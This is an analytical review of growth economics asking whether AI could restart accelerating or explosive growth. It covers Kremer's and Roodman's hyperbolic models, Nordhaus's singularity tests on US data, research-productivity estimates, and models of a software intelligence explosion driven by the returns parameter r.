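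Kremer's figures partly support Garfinkel. Kremer defends the long-run trend by noting that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. But the contrast depends on the starting date. From 5000 BC to the year 1, the rate was 0.071%, almost the same as in the following 1,600 years. The later period had on average about seven times as many people, so with a B of 0.55, growth should have been about three times as fast. Instead, population doubled roughly every thousand years for more than six millennia, with large swings, and that pace is close to Hanson's farming mode.

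Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B already rules out a value of one. He replied to Garfinkel that the important question is whether B exceeds zero, since any positive value makes growth hyperbolic. He also objected that nobody can judge how well a curve fits without saying how its errors should behave, and noted that Kremer had at least tested his. He accepted that growth might have accelerated in episodes.

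Roodman is right about the mathematics, but his reply doesn't settle the historical question. If growth jumped once with farming and again with industry, a single curve fitted to the whole period would still have a positive B, so a positive B cannot show that growth was accelerating between the jumps or that another jump is coming.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's model already contains the leading explanation for why the acceleration ended. People can have only so many children, however well fed they are, so technology that keeps speeding up must eventually grow faster than population. From then on, income per person rises. Above a certain income, parents choose to have fewer children, because their time is worth more and they invest more in educating each child. This change, called the demographic transition, breaks the feedback loop between output and ideas, since a richer world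 no longer produces more potential inventors.

The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to figures that Roodman cites. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halved. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Within a decade of publication, population had begun to depart from the curve.

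Slower population growth also reduces output growth directly, because there are fewer new workers. In Roodman's data, it accounts for a little over half of the fall in world growth between the 1960s and the 2010s. It affects ideas more slowly, through research effort. Once higher output no longer raises the population, nothing in the old loop accelerates that effort.

The timing fits less well. American income per person was already growing steadily in the late nineteenth century, while world population growth kept rising until 1968. Kremer's model also implies that technological progress should probably keep speeding up for some time after population growth starts to fall, because earlier increases have a delayed effect, but there is no sign of this in the American record. Roodman adds that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income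 per person hardly changed.

In Jones's accounting, more education and a rising share of people in research made up for slower population growth. That is plausible, but it makes the steady 2% growth partly a coincidence, because these temporary sources of growth happened to expand at about the right speed. There is still no explanation of constant growth as simple as Kremer's explanation of acceleration.

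### Whether machine labour could restart it

If the loop broke because richer people have fewer children, AI workers might restore it, since an economy can build more of them. A company can spend its profits on computers and run more AI researchers on them. Labour would then become an input that investment can increase, and several growth models of AI start from this step. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another great acceleration, though he treats his curve as a sign of where the economy might go rather than as a timetable.

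History gives this inference some support. While more output still meant more people, growth eventually sped up, and the smallest isolated societies fell behind. But the extra people in Kremer's loop could do every kind of work that existed. The historical data include no new kind of worker that could do only some of the tasks in research and production, so they cannot show what happens if AI can do only some of them.

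The new loop could also be much stronger or weaker than the old one. In Kremer's model, doubling technology supported eight times as many people because land was the only fixed input and people needed little more than food. How many extra AI researchers a doubling of technology would pay for depends on the cost of chips and electricity, which ancient population figures don't measure. β may also have changed since the time when most inventors were farmers.

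Explosive growth would lie far outside the range of the historical data. Growth averaged 5% a year in the 1960s, the fastest calendar decade in Roodman's series, which is a sixth of the 30% threshold. An equation that fits growth rates from 0.005% to 5% could break down well before 30%. Roodman gives one example of how that might happen. When he extended a multi-input version of his model to include natural resources depleted by economic activity, output still took off after long near-stagnation, but then it fell almost to zero.

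## Do steady gains in computing speed up the whole economy?

People who expect accelerating change usually rely less on ancient output figures than on the price trends of modern technologies, especially computing. Computing has become cheaper about as steadily as Kurzweil predicted. His law of accelerating returns also requires cheaper computing to speed up the whole economy. The Yale economist William Nordhaus has done the most careful work on whether it does.

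### How fast computing and AI became cheaper

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reports that the cost of a standard computation fell 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, after inflation. He must mean that a dollar bought 53% more computing each year, which is a fall in cost of about 35%, because a literal 53% annual fall would have cut the cost by a factor of 10^24, and his chart spans only 10^16. At the 35% rate, a dollar in 2014 bought nearly 50 trillion times as much computing as in 1940. The amount doubled about every 20 months, although chip makers needed ever more researchers to keep up the pace.

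AI has become cheaper about six times as fast as computing, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years, that price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. This means it halved about 3.7 times a year, compared with 0.6 times for computing. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

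How fast prices fall depends on what one measures. The price of reaching a given score fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates that range from 3-fold to 1,000-fold. All of these rates are much faster than is normal in other industries.

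### When a fast sector lifts the whole economy

How much a cheaper technology adds to growth depends on how much of the economy's spending goes to it. Suppose output depends on computing power raised to a fixed exponent of 0.02, and computing power grows by 50% a year. Computing then adds about 0.8 percentage points to growth each year. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) uses an equation of this kind to show how exponential growth in computing can make up for its diminishing returns. This contribution to growth is steady, whereas Kurzweil's law requires a rising one.

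For the contribution to rise, spending has to shift towards the fast-improving sector. Falling prices don't guarantee this, because people may buy more of something as it gets cheaper and still spend less on it in total. Nordhaus considers an economy with two sectors, information and handicrafts. To put numbers on his example, suppose that productivity grows by 20% a year in information and 1% a year in handicrafts, and that consumers begin by spending half their money on each. After about 27 years, the price of information relative to handicrafts has fallen to a hundredth of its starting level. Whether information's share of spending rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

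| Elasticity of substitution | Information's share of spending after 27 years | Overall growth by then | Growth in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 2.6% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 18% | 20% |

If the elasticity of substitution between the things people buy is 0.5, information becomes so cheap that households spend little of their budget on it, and economic growth slows to the rate of the handicrafts sector. William Baumol described this mechanism, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. If the elasticity is 1.5, growth speeds up but never exceeds 20%, the rate of the fastest sector. Easy substitution can therefore raise growth a great deal without making it unbounded.

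Nordhaus tested this on 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their spending share, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telecommunications, internet services and other information products were a partial exception, since their combined share rose as they got cheaper.

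### Why unbounded growth needs substitution in production

Production differs from consumption because one of its inputs, information capital such as computers and software, can be accumulated. In Nordhaus's model, output comes from labour and information capital, K. The technology built into that capital, A, improves at a steady rate h, and a fixed fraction s of output is invested in new capital.

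If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, growth settles at a constant rate. That rate is 5% if the number of workers is fixed, capital's share of income is one third and technology improves by 10% a year. If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck. Capital's share of income shrinks towards zero, and so does growth in output per person, because nothing else in the model improves.

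If the elasticity is above one, capital's share rises towards 100% and labour gradually stops mattering. Output becomes proportional to A × K. Ignoring wear and tear, this gives

growth rate of output = h + s c A

where c is a constant. Since A itself grows exponentially, the growth rate rises for ever. Nordhaus calls this a singularity, but output in his model never reaches infinity at a finite date. Its long-run path is a double exponential, the same shape that Kurzweil preferred.

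Nordhaus simulated the model with 10% annual improvement in technology, a constant workforce and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth took off after about 70 years, although technology kept improving at the same rate. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, even as labour's share of income dwindled, because output was growing faster than that share was shrinking.

### Six tests on American data

If the model is right, several changes should appear in the data as the economy approaches this kind of growth. The table gives Nordhaus's results from the 2017 version of his paper. The published version has the same six tests, and he again tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near. He counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, a lower threshold than the usual 30% for explosive growth.

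| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100 |
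| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than a century away |
| Statistics miss productivity gains from computing | No broad acceleration outside the information industries | Negative | None |

The elasticity matters most in the theory, but it is also where the data are least helpful. Estimates for capital as a whole are too close to one to show whether the elasticity is above or below it. Estimates for information capital alone suggest an elasticity above one, but for the equipment part it may have been below one since 2000.

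In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital earns 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on which past years one extrapolates from. Nordhaus regards the measured rise as an upper bound because he counts all income other than labour compensation as capital income, including the value of living in one's own home.

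The last test responds to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics miss a surge of productivity from Silicon Valley. Nordhaus accepts that the statistics understate some improvements, such as those in mobile phones. But if other industries were using much better computers than the statistics recorded, the unrecorded improvement would raise their measured TFP growth. Up to 2014 there was no widespread rise of this kind.

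The productivity result is close to decisive against the strong claim of accelerating change. Computing became trillions of times cheaper, while American productivity growth rose and then fell back. Kurzweil concedes part of this in a passage from his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. He writes that measured productivity growth has slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s, and calls this a great economic mystery. Nordhaus's model makes the slowdown much less mysterious, because in it cheaper computing raises growth only modestly unless computing can replace other inputs.

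Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that the model in an early draft of Nordhaus's paper was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, but he thought it set a good standard for later attempts. A model in which AI improves technology itself, rather than adding to capital, would have different warning signs.

### What newer data show

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues three of Nordhaus's tests (productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share) and adds other series. In July 2026 the lab rated six of its 12 indicators neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The neutral indicators included growth in output, TFP and output per hour. These ratings fit the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary estimate of 0.8% TFP growth in 2025, slightly below the average that Nordhaus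 found for 2000–2014.

The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business capital. These ratings are weaker evidence than the label suggests, because the lab compares each series with simulations in which its trend went flat in 2010. A share that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. The lab describes both series as continuing their historical upward trends, and neither rating implies that the rise has sped up.

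Nordhaus found that computers and similar equipment were a shrinking share of the capital stock, but by 2026 information-processing equipment had regained its early-2000s share of business equipment. Electricity generation was also growing slightly faster than usual. A boom in building data centres would produce both changes, whether or not it later raised productivity.

The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because an explosion could move the ratio either way. The ratio might rise at first, if machines multiplied before they raised output much, but it would later fall as each unit of capital produced more and more. The negative result on that test therefore deserves little weight.

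### Would a threshold show up in advance?

Someone who expects AI to transform the economy could accept all of these results. If growth accelerates only when machines can do nearly everything that workers do, productivity and capital's share of income might look ordinary until shortly before that point. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) gives a reason to expect something like this. If only AI workers can restore the old feedback loop between output and ideas, growth stays steady until they arrive, so a century of steady growth is no evidence against a later explosion.

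Nordhaus recognises how much the last step of automation could matter. He notes that reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but replacing the last pilot with a machine makes it infinite. The same arithmetic can apply to a whole economy. Suppose that every task is essential, that machines take over one more percentage point of tasks each year at negligible cost, and that workers move to the tasks that remain. Growth in output per worker would not look unusual for the first half-century, rising from 1% in the first year to 2% a year once machines do half the tasks. It then reaches 11% a year when machines do 90% of tasks and 25% when they do 95%.

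In this example, however, growth rises for decades between the halfway point and the explosion. If machines took over one percentage point a month, output per worker would rise by almost 14% in the first year, so the tests would detect the change at once, but only a few years before the explosion. A threshold stays hidden only if AI becomes able to do most jobs before businesses use it for many of them. That is quite possible, since businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity.

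The projected dates are much less robust than the test results. In Nordhaus's simulated economy, capital's share rises from 40% to 80% once capital per worker, adjusted for quality, has grown about 7,800-fold. If better technology produced all of that growth, it would take 94 years at 10% a year, but only three and a half at the 13-fold annual rate that Roodman and Bye found for AI. Most capital consists of buildings, vehicles and machinery that do not improve nearly that fast, so the second figure is not a forecast. But it does mean that a trend from the early 2000s is a poor guide to when AI might take over a large share of production.

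One of the Stanford indicators comes closer to measuring the threshold itself. It measures the share of customer spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counting the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and the machines that make it, without human labour. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. This is some evidence that full automation of production was not close, but the indicator does not measure what AI could do if businesses used it more widely.

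So the threshold objection greatly weakens the projections to 2100 and beyond, but it does little to defend Kurzweil's law, which contains no threshold. Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that the economy was already growing double-exponentially, and the tests show that it was not.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Productivity may not grow exponentially. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity tends to rise by the same percentage each year, but *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that it rises by the same amount. If so, its growth rate falls as technology advances, whereas the strong claim requires it to rise.

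Income per worker would still rise by more dollars each year than the last, because better technology makes it worthwhile to give each worker more machines. If capital earns a third of income, output per worker rises roughly in proportion to TFP to the power of 1.5. Its percentage growth rate nevertheless drifts towards zero.

Philippon finds that the size of the annual gain in TFP changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, so a sufficiently important technology, possibly AI, might change it again. Computing apparently did not change it. According to NYU Stern, where Philippon teaches, American TFP has followed a straight line for the past 90 years, a period that includes the entire history of the electronic computer.

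The evidence that TFP grows in a straight line is stronger for recent decades than for the long run. Over many centuries, a line that gets steeper every century or two looks much like an exponential curve, and Philippon's model can place those bends wherever they best fit the data. Even over 90 years the two shapes are hard to tell apart. If TFP triples in that time, a straight line and an exponential with the same start and end never differ by more than about 16%. According to one critique, summarised in an online *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, exponentials fit the longer record better, and the straight line fits recent data better mostly because of how the model treats random errors.

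In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since strengthened the case for additive growth in the United States. Their statistical method favours growth by constant amounts over growth by constant percentages, even when they start by assuming that constant amounts are unlikely. They also find that professional forecasts and productivity data from other countries fit the additive model but not the exponential one.

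If growth comes in constant additions, the idea production function must have a high β. A β of one gives constant additions only if the number of researchers is fixed. Research effort has grown enormously since 1930, so β must be greater than one if extra researchers contribute anything.

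## Diminishing returns to research effort

To estimate β, economists have to measure how fast something improved and how much research went into improving it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured both for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. In almost every case, research effort rose steeply while the growth it produced stayed level or fell.

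### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of an outcome divided by the effective number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved. Romer's model assumes that research productivity stays constant, so measuring it tests that assumption directly.

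"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually measures research effort as research spending divided by the average income of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. For the whole economy, the spending figure is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Research productivity is TFP growth, averaged by decade, divided by research effort. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and TFP growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity fell 41-fold.

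The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The research figures come from more than 35 multinational companies, with conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba counted only in proportion to the share of their patents that concern semiconductors.

The crop data compare yields per acre with public and private research on each crop. The cancer and heart disease data compare falling death rates with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. In a separate series on new drugs, drug companies' research effort rose ninefold from 1970, while annual approvals in the United States showed very little trend.

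The table shows results from the 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). Where the table shows a range, the draft used two measures of research. For crops, one measure covers seed improvement alone and the other adds crop protection.

| Case | Period | Annual change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
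| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | −5.7% to −0.6% | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −7.2% to −3.7% | – |
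| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The medical cases have no β because their outcomes are not percentage growth rates. Research productivity does not always fall steadily. In cancer research, it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then declined.

The firm data are more representative than the case studies but harder to interpret. The 469 firms in the table increased their research effort 3.8-fold, and their sales growth per researcher fell by a factor of 9.2. But a firm's sales growth can slow because it has saturated its market, even if its researchers are as productive as before. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. When Bloom and his co-authors included those decades and treated any growth below 1% as 1%, research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year.

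The blog Nintil cites a 2020 study by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

### From research productivity to β

If λ is one, the idea production function makes research productivity equal to δA^(−β). Each 1% improvement in technology then lowers research productivity by about β per cent, which gives

β = annual fall in research productivity ÷ annual growth of technology

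For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, so β is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year and TFP grew by about 1.5%, so β is above three. The estimate is 3.4 in the draft and 3.1 in the published version. The reciprocal of 3.1 is the r of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use in their analysis of explosive growth.

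Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year, λ is one and β is 3.1. Productivity then grows by 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3% a year. It doubles in about 54 years, while research effort rises more than eightfold. If research effort stopped growing, productivity growth would halve within 25 years.

Chip making needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain its pace, but it still has the mildest diminishing returns of any case with a clearly positive β, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of transistor counts therefore took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. With a β of 3.1, the same 21 doublings would have required more than 10^19 times as many researchers.

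Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly, and Bloom and colleagues think effort grew because many industries wanted better computers. A company will keep hiring researchers, even as each one achieves less, if the next chip is worth enough.

The size of β also depends on how one measures technology. The number of transistors on a chip rises with the square of how finely a manufacturer can draw them. Measuring fineness instead would halve the measured growth rate, and the same research data would give a β of 0.4. TFP in the semiconductor industry, which is closer to the measure used for the whole economy, gives a β of about 0.3 in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. Hardware has unusually mild diminishing returns on all three measures, but its β should not be read as exactly one fifteenth of the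 economy's.

These data constrain r more tightly than λ or β separately. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the draft's β for the whole economy falls from 3.4 to about 2.6, but r stays at about 0.29. For chips, r is about 5 either way. But λ does change the effect of a sudden surge in research effort. With a λ of 0.75, a sudden tenfold increase in researchers would make progress only 5.6 times as fast. Research effort grew by a few per cent a year in the past, so history offers little guidance about what would happen if a company switched on a million AI researchers in one month.

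### Disputes over what to count

One objection is that percentage growth is the wrong standard. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn between 1980 and 2008. Agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150, so the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Ideas became harder to find only if growth is measured in percentages rather than bushels. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 draft, also questions why percentages should be the benchmark.

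Bloom and his co-authors largely concede the point about wording, writing that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That question is also the relevant one for forecasts of accelerating change, because they are about growth rates. A constant gain in bushels from constant research corresponds to a β of one.

A bigger problem in the corn example is that β depends heavily on which research one counts. It is about one if the input is all agricultural research and that input is constant, but between 4.5 and 7.2 if the input is only research aimed at corn. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since work on soil or plant genetics can help corn without being about corn.

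The whole-economy estimate is less sensitive. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less talented. If so, graduate pay understates the rise in the cost of a researcher of constant quality. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with wages growing one percentage point a year faster, which lowered β to 2.5. Using GDP per person instead of wages gave 2.6. They also replaced spending with headcounts of researchers in the United States, the OECD, and the OECD plus China and Russia. With the wider headcounts, research productivity fell by a similar amount or more. These changes leave r between about 0.3 and 0.4.

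Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average ability of researchers falls as the profession expands, because the people best suited to research tend to enter it first. Using earnings data, they estimate that this fall has been substantial and explains much of the decline in research productivity. The effect lasts only while the share of people doing research is rising. A measure based on spending should already capture some of it, if employers pay weaker researchers less, but any part it misses means that the true β is lower than 3.1.

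This matters more for AI than for human research policy. Every copy of an AI researcher is as able as the original, so adding copies would not lower average ability. The copies might still duplicate one another's work, perhaps more than people do, because they would tend to have the same ideas.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are the problem. They find that firms now obtain more patents for a given amount of research than they used to. The link between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth has stayed fairly steady over four decades, which suggests that patents have not become less valuable. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined.

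If that is right, growth per researcher has fallen partly because of something other than research. The decline still counts against extrapolating past growth, because the economy got less growth for each researcher whatever the cause. But it changes what AI could fix, since more researchers can compensate for ideas that are hard to find but may do little about whatever else has been holding firms back.

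### Theories in which effort spreads over more products

In the late 1990s several economists proposed models that reconcile rising research effort with steady growth while keeping Romer's assumption. These models are often called Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as the constant replacement of old products by better ones. In these models, a larger population supports more kinds of product, so research effort spreads over more product lines. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Research productivity could then be constant for every product even though it appears to fall for the economy as a whole.

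The choice of theory matters greatly for AI. If β were zero for each product, AI that multiplied the researchers working on every product would permanently raise the growth rate, and the rate could keep rising as better technology led to more research.

This is why Bloom and his co-authors studied individual products. Research productivity fell for chips and for nearly every crop measure, and it should not have fallen if the extra researchers were merely moving to new products. It also fell within most firms, which counters the objection that the firm is the right unit to study and that more firms now make chips. In every sales sample, fewer than 5% of firms had research productivity that changed by less than 1% a year.

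The opposite theory is that each product soon reaches its limits and growth comes from inventing new ones, as electricity followed steam. That growth would appear in aggregate data even if case studies of old products missed it. If new products kept research productivity constant, a 23-fold increase in research effort should have raised TFP growth 23-fold.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining gap in their argument. All the additional researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new ones just as productively. They think this unlikely, because no growth model explains why the number of inventors of new products would stay fixed while the population grew. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite two statistical comparisons, by Kruse-Andersen and by Herzer, in which models with a positive β fit recent data better than rival models.

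### Wasted research and borrowed progress

Research productivity might also be falling because research is badly organised. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on the Progress Forum, warns against drawing conclusions about ideas themselves before ruling out such explanations. For example, large firms may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, governments may have cut back too far on basic science, and drug companies may keep repeating one another's failures. Myers and Tham note in a study of academic science that economists have struggled to work out how much knowledge is lost to such problems.

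Waste would have to be enormous to explain most of the decline, though. Suppose none of the research in the 1930s was wasted and 90% of today's research is. That accounts for a tenfold fall in research productivity and leaves another fourfold fall unexplained. Even under this extreme assumption, β would be about 1.3 and r would be roughly 0.8, still below one.

Spillovers between fields are a more serious problem for the estimates for individual industries. Chip makers benefit from advances in optics, chemistry and software that other people paid for. Suppose those advances made chip researchers 3% more productive each year. Without them, research productivity would have fallen by 10% a year instead of 7%, and β would be 0.29 rather than 0.2. Chip designers also use better computers every year, so the measured β already includes some help from the chips themselves. A forecaster who adds that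 help as extra research effort counts it twice.

The error would matter most when one field suddenly accelerates. If AI compressed ten years of chip research into one, chip makers would have only one year of progress in optics to borrow from, unless AI accelerated optics as well. Spillovers can also support rapid growth, because progress in one automated field helps the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these links between sectors explicitly in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

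### What the measurements mean for the three conceptions

The chip data count against accelerating change, even though chips are the best example of a smooth curve. Kurzweil's equation implies that an 18-fold increase in researchers should have made chips improve about 18 times as fast, but they improved at a steady 35% a year. The curve was smooth because companies kept hiring researchers, so anyone who extends it assumes that research effort will keep growing by about 7% a year. If effort had stopped growing, the annual improvement would have halved in about 14 years, even with hardware's mild β.

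Another Progress Forum post, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, replies that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over the long run this has usually outweighed the growing difficulty, since growth accelerated. Much of that improvement came from having more people. In Kremer's Malthusian world, population growth accelerates only if r exceeds one third, and the modern estimate is 0.32, just below that. So either research had better returns in the distant past than it does now, the modern estimate is a little too low, or the ancient acceleration had other causes, and the data are too rough to tell which.

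Estimates of β neither directly support nor refute the strong event-horizon claim. They do allow conditional forecasts. For example, if AI raised cumulative research effort a thousandfold, an r of 0.32 implies that productivity would rise about ninefold. The strong claim is true only if such forecasts are worthless. But β describes research by people whose abilities changed little over the period, and it varies across fields and sometimes across decades. Smarter researchers might find productive lines of research that humans had missed, so the ninefold figure is highly uncertain.

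The intelligence explosion depends on β most directly. Suppose AI did all research and the amount of research effort rose in proportion to technology. With a β of 3.1, doubling technology would double research effort but make each further percentage gain 8.6 times as hard, so the next doubling would take more than four times as long. Progress would slow down despite the feedback loop in which each improvement helps produce the next.

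With hardware's β of 0.2, the same doubling of effort would far outweigh a 15% increase in difficulty, so each doubling would take only 57% as long as the last. Chip makers would still have to build factories before using the new designs, which limits how short the generation time can get. Neither value of β applies to AI software, which needs no factories and has its own returns to research.

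## When self-improving AI research speeds itself up

Unlike chips or crops, AI software can do the research that improves it. Suppose that AI systems have taken over all the work of AI research and run on a fixed stock of computers. Let C be the available computing power and A the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing yields. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is

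R = C × A

Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With hardware fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ exceeds β (the condition r > 1 stated earlier) and falls if r is below one. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

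This condition is a precise version of the premise that I. J. Good left out. If r were 0.5, each generation of machines would still design a better one, but each doubling would take longer than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone.

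### What different values of r imply

Suppose λ is one and the first doubling takes six months. The table uses three values of r from published estimates, plus the threshold value.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain | When A would reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6.0, 6.9, 8.0, 9.2 | 10.3 years | Never |
| 1 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 6.0, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3.1 years | After 4.6 years |
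| 1.9 | 6.0, 4.3, 3.1, 2.2 | 1.7 years | After 1.8 years |

Each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last when r is 0.83, 0.89 times as long when it is 1.2, and 0.72 times as long when it is 1.9. Progress can be very fast even when r is slightly below one, since software would still become a thousand times as efficient in about ten years. The model slows down when r is 0.83 and diverges when it is 1.2, and the difference between those values is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

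The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how quickly it accelerates. If AI researchers duplicated so much of one another's work that λ was only 0.3, then with an r of 1.2 each doubling would take just 3% less time than the one before. The model would then diverge after nearly 15 years instead of 4.6. The model also ignores the generation time by treating feedback as instantaneous.

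### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this method with three statistical ones. Estimating λ, β and δ separately requires measurements of efficiency on at least four dates, and more if progress is noisy, but few areas of software have that many.

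Programmers have continually updated Stockfish, a free chess program, and anyone can measure how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83, just below the threshold, using Stockfish's record from 2013 to 2024, which includes a sudden jump in 2020 when the program adopted neural networks. Their estimates for other kinds of software vary widely. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists them as 1.1 for linear programming, about 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation's effects on the economy, uses 1.25 as a typical value.

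In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied three areas of AI research: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each area. They measured output using earlier estimates of how fast the amount of computing needed to train a model of a given quality had fallen. Those estimates give only one average growth rate per area, so Ho and Whitfill used a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it as far as the data allow.

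The central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above one. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below one, so they are consistent with either acceleration or slowdown.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, work out what these estimates would mean. They average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

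That timetable depends on an implausible λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers made one another more productive and never duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and about six years if λ is 0.3.

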